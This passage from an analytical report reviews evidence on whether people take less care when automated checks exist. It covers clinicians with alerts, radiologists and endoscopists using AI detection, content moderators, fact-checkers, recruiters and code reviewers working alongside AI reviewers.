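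The trial also shows that clinicians often don't fully act on alerts they can dismiss. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, followed part of it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. Many red alerts concern gaps in the patient's history rather than dangerous drugs, so the 23.2% isn't directly comparable with the 8.3% that students missed despite correct alerts. Still, it suggests that overrides can reduce the benefit of alerts far more in a busy clinic than they did in the experiment.

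In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a Nigerian study, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 health workers draft a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and then revise the plan. They treat the drafts as unassisted care, but the workers knew when drafting that comments would follow, and no comparison group worked without the model. If that made them less careful, comparing the drafts with the revised plans would exaggerate the model's benefit. Even so, physicians who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement in the revised plans. The workers adopted about a third of the model's recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physicians'.

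## Radiologists and endoscopists working with AI detection

A prescribing alert can respond only after a doctor has entered an order, but a hospital can use software that detects cancers in medical images at three points. The software can show its marks only after a radiologist has read the image, draw boxes on the screen while the doctor is looking, or score the images beforehand to determine how many people read them.

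Only the first placement puts radiologists in much the same position as the accounts clerk. Unlike the payment program, which can stop an invoice by itself, detection software can only mark a suspicious spot for a doctor to assess.

### After the radiologist's own reading

Radiologists using the older mammography software, known as computer-aided detection, were supposed to search the image unaided, then look at the software's marks and search again. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested whether people search less thoroughly when they know the marks will follow. Fifty-two people without expertise in reading mammograms looked for clusters of tiny calcium specks, a possible sign of cancer, in 100 synthetic images. Each did this with and without the software, and eye trackers recorded where 48 of them looked.

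Before any marks appeared, people expecting them covered significantly less of the image than they did when working without software. This is relaxation in the strict sense, but it did not measurably harm their results. They found many more of the targets that the software marked than they did without it, and about as many of the unmarked ones. But they could search again once the marks appeared, and this second look may have made up for the shorter first one. In Cymek's robot experiment, by contrast, people covered the normal amount but detected less.

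*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study in which professional readers did much worse. The study followed a British trial in which 50 radiologists and other trained readers judged 180 cases with and without a program called ImageChecker. On average, the program made no significant difference. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the program had failed to mark, too few to show how readers handled its failures.

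Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The program had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong place in 11, and marked nothing in 9. It missed 67% of the cancers, about twice its miss rate in the trial, and the researchers did not tell the readers this. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the program's marks. They missed so many cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the marks.

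| Share of cancers that readers recalled for further tests | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

Readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it, excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the films.

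As with the prescribing students, readers may have searched less carefully, or they may have noticed something suspicious and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues consider both explanations plausible. Readers could dismiss a finding this way even after a thorough search. They were instructed to study the films before consulting the program, but its marks were on the same printed sheets they used to record their findings, so they could easily have looked at the marks first.

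The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, which missing marks can't explain, and somewhat fewer healthy women. Either difference could be due to chance, but together they suggest that this group was more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance lowered recall of unmarked cancers by 9 points, as it may have for correctly marked ones, about 16 points of the 25-point gap remain unexplained. Weaker qualifications are an unlikely explanation, since 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

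Later, ten of the readers who had used the software answered a questionnaire about the new cases. The program's miss rate had doubled, but four of them thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Unlike the reviewer in the earlier model, these four hadn't noticed the change. Five of the ten found the program's marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting.

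Half the cases in this study were cancers, far more than in real screening, so the percentages don't apply to a clinic. But the pattern recurs in later experiments. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) summarises several in which correct marks reduced misses, but people missed more cancers when the software failed than when they had no software.

American clinics adopted the older software quickly after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying for it in 2001. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* reports that its use rose from 3.6% to 60.5% by 2006. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* recounts a large evaluation led by Joshua Fenton, which found more false positives and no significant gain in sensitivity, the share of cancers caught. *Computer-Aided Detection for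 Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a 2019 review, describes an analysis of three national surveys in which the software was associated with more recalls and fewer invasive cancers found, though it increased detection of an early, non-invasive form that is of debatable value to find.

These evaluations do not show that radiologists relaxed. A program could fail to raise sensitivity because it marked few cancers that radiologists would have missed, or because radiologists found more of the marked cancers but paid less attention to the rest of the image and missed more of the others. Telling these explanations apart requires separate sensitivity figures for marked and unmarked cancers rather than one overall figure.

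### Before the radiologist, as triage

Newer AI systems are accurate enough for screening programmes to use them to divide up the work. In a Swedish trial, software scored each woman's mammogram for risk. Mammograms with the highest scores went to two radiologists and the rest to one, and the software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is standard. The software therefore acted both before and during the radiologists' reading.

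*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 randomly assigned women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with two readers, a statistically significant difference. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so false alarms were no more common with AI support. Radiologists also had fewer mammograms to read with AI support.

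Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). Chance could explain that difference, but the trial was designed to test only whether AI support was appreciably worse on this measure, and the results showed that it was not.

The rates imply roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Combined with the sensitivity figures, they imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. So radiologists with AI support found about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity therefore rose mostly because screening found more cancers, and only a little because fewer appeared afterwards.

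The trial tested the whole arrangement, including the software, the risk scores, the highlighting and the change from two readers to one for most women. That is the right comparison for a health service deciding whether to adopt it, but it can't show whether each radiologist took less care. The sensitivity of 80.5% could have come from radiologists looking just as hard as before while the software added to what they found. They could also have skimmed the low-scoring mammograms and missed cancers they would once have caught, while the highlighting helped them find more cancers elsewhere.

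To tell the difference, researchers could take cancers that the software scored as low risk and compare how often radiologists catch them with and without seeing the score. In the trial, any harm from reduced care did not outweigh the software's benefits.

### Alongside the endoscopist

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software searches the live video at the same time and draws a box around a suspected growth, so the endoscopist can wait for a box instead of searching the whole picture. Troya and colleagues found in an eye-tracking experiment that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on.

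In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how endoscopists who had been using AI detection performed without it. Four Polish centres had installed the software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months or so before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

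Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later group. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

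In the same later period, the detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3%. Comparing only the later procedures would suggest that AI raised detection by about three points. But the rate with AI was still lower than the 28.4% before installation, although chance could explain that difference. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials could exaggerate the software's benefit in the same way if doctors in the comparison group have become less careful through using AI on other days.

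### Lost skill, relaxed attention or different patients

The word "deskilling" in the study's title suggests that doctors had lost an ability. An endoscopist who has lost skill searches carefully and still fails to recognise an adenoma, whereas one whose attention has relaxed could recognise it but doesn't search well enough to notice it. After a hospital removes the software, lost skill should persist until the doctor has practised, but relaxed attention could recover much sooner, once the doctor gets used to working without help.

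Three months of using AI for about half of endoscopists' procedures seems too short to erase decades of practice, so relaxed attention is the more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible. But this doesn't quite fit the definition of relaxation used here, because the doctors could see when the software was off and knew that no second check was coming. If their attention had slipped, they must have carried the habit over from procedures with AI.

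van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting less and put more effort into other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The letter accepts this as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is off or wrong.

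There is little direct evidence of any change in behaviour. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. They cite the experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues as showing that physicians detected less when they expected AI support, but the participants were not experts, and the drop was in their coverage of the image.

The fall may also have had nothing to do with the doctors, because the adenoma detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how often doctors miss them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, and suggested that doctors might have been rushed or tired.

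Given the reason for the increase, a change in patients is a stronger explanation than fatigue. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists. The study counted only these patients, not those who came for screening, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than its figures suggest, or not at all. But patients from further down a waiting list could easily have had fewer adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more often male, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

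Either fewer adenomas among the patients or a general loss of attention would lower detection both with and without AI, so the 25.3% rate with AI can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparison with a similar centre that never installed AI could have helped, but the study included none. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as "hypothesis-generating".

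### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
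|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced group's gain with AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This is consistent with a small loss, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31% is unlikely.

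Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. An effect that lasts only while doctors are using AI would point to attention rather than skill. However, the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to form a habit. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are probably the easiest to miss.

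A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation because its endoscopists kept alternating between rooms with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed them for three years and compared 4,712 matched patients. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. This is evidence against the idea that using AI leaves doctors less attentive when they later work without it, though three more years of practice could have hidden a small lasting effect. All the patients came from one centre, and the research team included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes.

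Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, observed that doctors in the Japanese data had found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggested that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths by flagging trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team gave the counts as 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. The counts for high-grade adenomas, the stage closest to cancer, were similar, at 79 without AI and 72 with it. The invasive cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across. Doctors would seldom overlook a growth that large, with or without AI, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

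None of this is evidence that a few months with AI causes a lasting loss of skill. A temporary loss of attention remains possible, but of the three studies, only the Polish one found a fall in unaided detection, and a change in patients could explain that fall.

### Gains on marked cancers, losses on the others

An average can hide gains in some cases and losses in others. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed the British mammography trial in which the software had seemed to make no difference. For 44 of the 50 readers, the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, most of which it had marked. For the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on the 15 most difficult cancers. Six readers are very few, and the researchers chose how to divide the groups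 after seeing the data. But it makes sense that the best readers would lose most, because they can find cancers that the software misses.

A made-up example shows how a team can find more cancers while the radiologist gets worse at catching the ones the software misses. Suppose the software marks 85 of every 100 cancers. A radiologist working alone catches 80% of those 85 and 55% of the other 15, which tend to be harder for people too, for a total of about 76. With the software, the radiologist catches 90% of the marked cancers but only 35% of the unmarked ones, for a total of about 82. The radiologist's conditional catch rate, the share of the software's misses that the radiologist catches, has dropped by more than a third.

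The software misses 15% of cancers, and the radiologist working unaided misses 24%. Multiplying these rates gives fewer than 4 cancers in 100 missed by both, but in the example both miss nearly 10. About half of the excess arises because the same cancers are hard for both to detect, and the other half because the radiologist has become less careful about unmarked images.

Whether the software helps overall depends on what share of cancers it marks. In this example, the radiologist's detection rate rises 10 points on marked cancers and falls 20 points on unmarked ones, so the radiologist catches more cancers with the software only if it marks more than two-thirds of them. If it marked one-third, as in the set that Alberdi and colleagues assembled, the radiologist would catch 53% of cancers with the software and 63% without it.

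## Content moderators, fact-checkers and recruiters

Social media platforms usually run detection software before human review, whereas hospitals have placed it before, during and after a doctor's reading. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models an arrangement in which a program decides whether to keep or remove each new post and whether to add it to a queue for human review. The program also picks the next post from the queue when a moderator becomes free. Moderators therefore see mainly posts that are hard for the software to classify, and they know that it has already screened them.

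It is less clear whether users who report posts are upstream or downstream of the check. They see only posts that have passed any filter run at posting, but their reports can prompt another check by a moderator or by software. Platforms differ in what they tell these users afterwards. According to *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), YouTube shows a thank-you message, while Facebook typically promises to tell users its decision and lets them look up their past reports. Someone who often reports posts on Facebook could learn how often reports lead to action, much as the accounts clerk may hear which invoices the payment filter stopped.

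The closest match to the accounts office would be a moderator who approves a post knowing that software may still remove it. There seems to be no study of whether such moderators take less care. *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024) summarises interviews with 16 Reddit moderators, which found that the site's Automod program took over menial work and greatly reduced their workload, but also created new problems. A lighter workload could give moderators more time for each remaining post, which might make them more careful.

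Platforms have also cut the number of people who check. The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025) reports that X had halved its moderators in the European Union since 2023, to 1,486, and that a contractor for Meta cut more than 2,000 jobs in Barcelona. These cuts differ from relaxation because the employer makes them, and each remaining moderator may work as carefully as before. They can still raise the human miss rate, so any study that compares a platform before and after automation would have to separate the effect of job cuts from that of relaxation.

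### Users who see that someone is moderating

The closest direct evidence concerns users. *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?* (Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues, 2021) studied people who spent two days on a simulated social network. They saw a harassing comment labelled as already flagged by other users, by an AI system or by an unnamed source. When they later saw a second, unmoderated harassing comment, they were less likely to flag it if the earlier label had named a source.

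Bhandari and colleagues suggest that participants thought their own efforts were dispensable, which would be relaxation. But participants could also have assumed, because the second comment wasn't flagged, that the moderator had seen it and found it acceptable. That would be closer to automation bias, as when the prescribing students trusted an order because no alert appeared. People can make this inference about a moderator that acts before them, but not about a filter that has yet to act.

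The study also compared named moderators with unnamed ones, so it can't show how much people would have flagged on a site with no moderation. The effect was not limited to software, since other users were one of the named sources. *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper from the same team, found that people trusted moderation decisions less when they came from an AI than from other users. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* adds that this difference appeared only when the comment was ambiguous. People might therefore leave clear abuse to the software and keep reporting borderline cases, which would be sensible if the software did catch clear abuse.

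Evidence is mixed on whether people feel less responsible when software can also act. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes experiments at the University of East Anglia in which people felt less in control when a virtual agent could also act. The bank loan study described earlier suggested the opposite. Neither study measured how carefully people checked.

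Large platforms could use their own records to test whether people who see automatic removals report less. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) used the score thresholds at which Facebook automatically hides or deletes comments to estimate how these interventions affect users' later behaviour. They studied commenters who might break the rules, but platforms could make a similar comparison for people who see the removals.

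### When Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot went down

ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism on English-language Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. This created an accidental test of what people do when the automated check disappears. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared the outages with normal operation.

The time taken to revert edits almost doubled while the bot was down. A significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted at first, but people on Wikipedia and their other software tools eventually caught up. The delay matters because everyone who reads the page in the meantime sees the vandalism.

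The average time to revert vandalism could have nearly doubled even if volunteers were working much harder than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bot reverts half of all vandalism almost instantly and people take ten minutes to revert each remaining edit, so the average is five minutes. If the bot stops and people still take ten minutes per edit, the average doubles, but they are now reverting twice as many edits.

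Their response also doesn't prove that they had been careless while the bot was running. The bot normally acts on new edits before most people see them, so the volunteers had less vandalism to find. It was also reasonable to leave the obvious cases to a fast program. A better test would use subtle vandalism that the bot never catches. If the bot had made volunteers less careful, they should have caught more of this vandalism during the outages than when the bot was running, unless the extra obvious vandalism took up all their time.

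The outages suggest that people can take work back from a machine when they see problems pile up, but this applies only partly to the accounts office. If a payment filter fails silently, the clerk doesn't see the problems, because the bad invoices go straight to payment. Unless the failure is announced or an invoice is returned, nothing prompts the clerk to check more carefully.

### Fact-checkers shown an AI's probability

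*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides better measurements of effort, from an online experiment in which the AI acted first. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In the main condition, they saw each statement with a probability that it was true, generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, without internet access. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

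In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements. In the second, participants judged 40 statements each under five arrangements, some with the AI's probability and some without. They put in roughly a tenth less effort when they saw the probability on every statement than when they knew only the overall share of true statements. The share of judgments involving an outside source fell from 69.4% to 63.0%, clicks on the search link from 41.8% to 37.2%, and time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds.

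Participants saved effort mostly where the AI's rating was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement rated certainly true than on one rated 50% likely to be true. That figure exaggerates the effect of seeing the rating, since statements with confident ratings are also slightly easier for people to judge. When similar statements were compared with and without the rating, seeing it saved 7.0 seconds on those rated very likely true, 4.4 seconds on those rated very likely false, and only 1.0 second on those in between.

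To find out whether this lost effort mattered, Agarwal and colleagues had to separate what participants learned for themselves from how they combined it with the AI's probability. They started with participants who saw no individual ratings, whose answers reflected only their own knowledge and searching, and estimated how good a person's own information was at each level of effort. They then applied these estimates to participants who saw the ratings, based on the effort those participants made, and compared their answers with the best possible combination of their own information and the AI's probability.

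Reduced effort lowered the chance that participants' own information pointed to the right answer by about 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among statements that the AI rated below 25%, the loss was 2.7 points. Misjudging how much to trust their own information and the AI did more harm overall. Weighting the two ideally would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only participants' overconfidence in their own information would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points.

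A simpler version of the model shows how overconfidence works. If the two sources are independent, a person should multiply the odds from the AI by the strength of their own evidence, giving each a weight (an exponent) of 1. Participants acted as if the weights were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own evidence. Suppose the AI puts the odds that a statement is true at 4 to 1, and a search finds evidence that is 2.5 times as likely to appear if the statement is false as if it is true. The correct odds are 1.6 to 1 in favour of true, but the participants' weights give about 0.7 to 1, so they would call the statement false.

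So although participants put in less effort, their larger mistake was relying on the AI too little. Whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better on average by copying it. Professionals had shown the same tendency. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview with Moehring, covers an earlier experiment with more than 225 radiologists, who gave too little weight to an AI that outperformed about three-quarters of them. They also treated its opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Seeing an uncertain AI rating made them less accurate than seeing none.

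| Who decides | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's rating | 68.9% |
| People, with the rating | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without the rating | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the rating | 74.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the AI should decide the cases it is confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's rating on those uncertain cases adds only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. But if people must make every decision, the rating is worth showing because it adds 3.5 points. The statements were politically neutral and the participants were amateurs, so the cut-off points would differ elsewhere.

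Reduced effort did little harm in this experiment, but that may not hold for someone who acts before the automated check. The participants could see which statements the AI had rated with high confidence, and they saved time on those while working almost as hard on the uncertain ones. A clerk who checks invoices before a filter does doesn't know which ones will be difficult for the filter, so a clerk who relaxes may do so on all of them, including those that most need a person. But the clerk also has no rating to rely on, which removes one reason for doing less. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

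Agarwal and colleagues set aside designs in which the person reports first and a program then combines the person's opinion with the AI's. They calculated that an ideal program using both would reach 75.3%, barely above the best arrangement they tested. But that calculation used answers from people who had already seen the AI's rating. People who reported first, knowing a program would make the final decision, might search more or less than these participants.

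### Recruiters given a better or worse AI

If people set their effort by how good they think the machine is, a better AI should make them work less. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software job. The applications came from an international survey that tested mathematical skills, so there was a correct answer to whether each candidate was good enough. Recruiters received their hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

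Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, one that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or one that was practically perfect. Recruiters knew the AI's stated accuracy and saw its recommendation while they considered the application, so its advice came before or during their own assessment. The results below cover the last 32 applications, after practice rounds with feedback, and adjust for differences between recruiters.

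| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20.2 s | 30.2 s | 18.8 s | 18.8 s |
| Decisions that followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, which Agarwal and colleagues cite as a fall in effort of nearly 40%. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent only 7% less time than those with no AI, and chance could explain that difference. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer than those with no AI. The number of sections that recruiters opened in each application, the study's other measure of effort, barely differed between the groups. So the experiment shows that a weak AI made people spend more time, but provides little evidence that a good one made them spend less than they would have alone.

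The effect on accuracy is weaker still. The one-point advantage of the 75% AI in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The advantage approached or just reached the usual threshold for significance only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as percentage. One said the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other said it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Any of these phrases could have produced the difference.

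Collins's main objection is that the recruiters lowered the better AI's accuracy from 85% to 74%. A rough estimate, based on how often recruiters followed each AI, is that they corrected about 8 of the better AI's 15 errors per 100 applications but overturned about 18 of its correct recommendations. They corrected about 24 of the weaker AI's 25 errors but overturned about 23 of its correct recommendations.

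On this estimate, recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker AI's mistakes and 52% of the better one's. Closer attention may explain some of that gap, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so 95% is too high for attention alone to explain. The weaker AI probably made many mistakes that were obvious to a person, while the better AI's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A second checker can therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes as the first checker improves, even if the second tries just as hard.

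Only part of this experiment would apply to a recruiter who decided before the filter did. Being told that a filter is 85% rather than 75% accurate could change how much care a recruiter thinks is necessary, whether the recruiter or the filter acts first. But recruiters with the weaker AI may have spent much of their extra time working out why its recommendation clashed with the application, and a recruiter who decides first hasn't seen a recommendation. Making a downstream filter worse, or describing it as worse, therefore won't necessarily produce the same extra attention.

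## Programmers whose code is also reviewed by AI

Many software projects don't let programmers add code to the shared version without review. A programmer first proposes the change, which is called a pull request on GitHub, the largest site for open-source software. Automated tests run on the proposal, and other programmers read it, comment on particular lines and ask for corrections. Once enough of them approve, someone merges the change into the shared code. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, the people who decide what to merge are called maintainers.

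*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. In the survey, 47% said their organisations had AI agents review the code those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it.

### The author and the reviewer

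Two people in this process may take less care because software also checks the code. The first is the author, who decides that a change is ready while knowing that tests, a colleague and perhaps an AI tool will examine it. The author is in the same position as the accounts clerk, but soon sees the result. GitHub says its AI reviewer, Copilot, usually finishes in under 30 seconds. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) explains that projects can also run it on unfinished drafts, so that authors can improve a change early. An author might therefore submit rough work and fix whatever the tool finds. A button beside each comment lets an AI agent make the correction, so fixing a mistake that the tool catches takes the author very little effort.

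The second is the human reviewer, who may read the code before or after the AI does. Copilot is so fast that its comments often appear before a person starts reading, which makes automation bias the more likely problem. The reviewer is upstream only of checks that run later, such as further tests before release.

The worry that programmers will take less care when someone else checks their code is older than AI. Hendrickson (2000), in *Better Testing, Worse Quality?*, argued that a strong testing team can have this effect. In her example, a company enlarged its test team, developers tested less of their own work, and the software got worse. Her characters discuss two remedies. Managers could put more emphasis on developers' own testing, or they could move some testers to other work so that the team looked smaller. The second remedy would change what developers believe about the later check,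 and risk compensation depends on that belief. cur.at's *Agile tester or quality engineer, who's to say?* quotes a later interview in which she also blames pressure to deliver, which makes it easy for developers to say "this isn't my problem anymore". Her argument rests on an example, not a measurement, and the later check was a team of people.

### Maintainers who started using Copilot's reviewer

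GitHub introduced the Copilot reviewer in February 2025. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers who used it with 1,902 who didn't, from March 2024 to February 2026. All worked on projects written mainly in Python.

Adopters might differ from other maintainers in many ways, so the researchers compared changes over time. They measured how each adopter's work changed after Copilot first appeared in it, then compared that with the change over the same months among maintainers who had not adopted it. As an invented example, if comments per change rose 20% among adopters and 5% among the others, the estimated effect would be about 14% (1.20 / 1.05 ≈ 1.14).

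That was their estimate for review comments per change. Adopters also reviewed about 10% more changes. The changes people submitted to them became smaller, with 14% fewer added lines, 34% fewer files and 16% fewer commits (the saved steps that make up a change).

Some of the 14% increase in comments could be Copilot's own output. Xu and colleagues count the review comments on each change a maintainer checked, and they describe maintainers as reviewing more comments, not writing more. Reviewers who had eased off would presumably write fewer comments, but the increase may not contradict relaxation if the count includes Copilot's.

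The 10% rise mostly reflects more incoming work. Adopters handled about 8% more changes from people and 5% more from bots, automated accounts that mostly make routine updates. Human submissions jumped in the first month, then fell below those of the comparison group, while bot submissions kept rising. A maintainer who reviews 10% more changes in the same hours has about 9% less time for each.

Adoption may also have followed the extra work instead of causing it. Maintainers have the most reason to switch on an AI reviewer when they are busy or expect to be. Xu and colleagues left out each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed change, and found a similar pattern when they measured what share of each maintainer's changes Copilot reviewed. Neither step rules out the possibility that a surge in work led maintainers to adopt the tool.

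The results for authors are just as hard to interpret. Authors may have split their work into smaller changes because an AI reviewer handles those better, but smaller changes are also easier for people to check. Human-written changes that Copilot reviewed were about 4% more likely to be merged at any given moment than changes it had not reviewed. Authors may have submitted better work, Copilot's comments may have helped them fix it sooner, or human reviewers may have approved it faster because Copilot had already looked. The first two explanations would lower the joint miss rate and the third could raise it, but the study didn't count the defects that got through.

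The results make it unlikely that maintainers stopped reviewing once Copilot arrived. But the results don't rule out that maintainers took less care with each change, because a reviewer can read less closely and still leave comments.

### Fewer comments per line of code

A study of human review over a longer period seems to point the other way. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) present falling human attention as a reason for audits in which developers must explain their code. They counted reviews in 2,135 open-source repositories, mostly from AI developers, and compared early 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026. A merged change counted as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

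The researchers put 42 high-volume accounts in a separate group. Each had merged 300 or more changes in at least one quarter, which suggests automation, though the researchers did not check how those accounts produced their code. The table's figures per reviewed change are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| | Changes with a human review | Lines per reviewed change | Human comments per reviewed change | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
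|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | 78% | 366 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary accounts, June 2026, no sign of AI | 79% | 603 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, June 2026, signs of AI | 71% | 772 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts, early 2024 | 49% | 228 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| High-volume accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 732 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Comments per 1,000 lines fell by more than half for ordinary accounts, whether or not a change showed signs of AI. Most of that fall came from changes getting larger. Among changes with no sign of AI, the average reviewed change grew by about 65%, while the number of comments on it fell by about a quarter. Even a reviewer who left the same number of comments on every change would have seemed much less attentive on the per-line measure. The line counts also include generated files and copied libraries, which few people would read closely.

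A careful reviewer should usually find more to say about a longer change. Reviewers probably paid less attention to each line. New projects with looser habits don't explain the fall in comments per line, because the rate also dropped by about half in the 332 projects active in every quarter studied.

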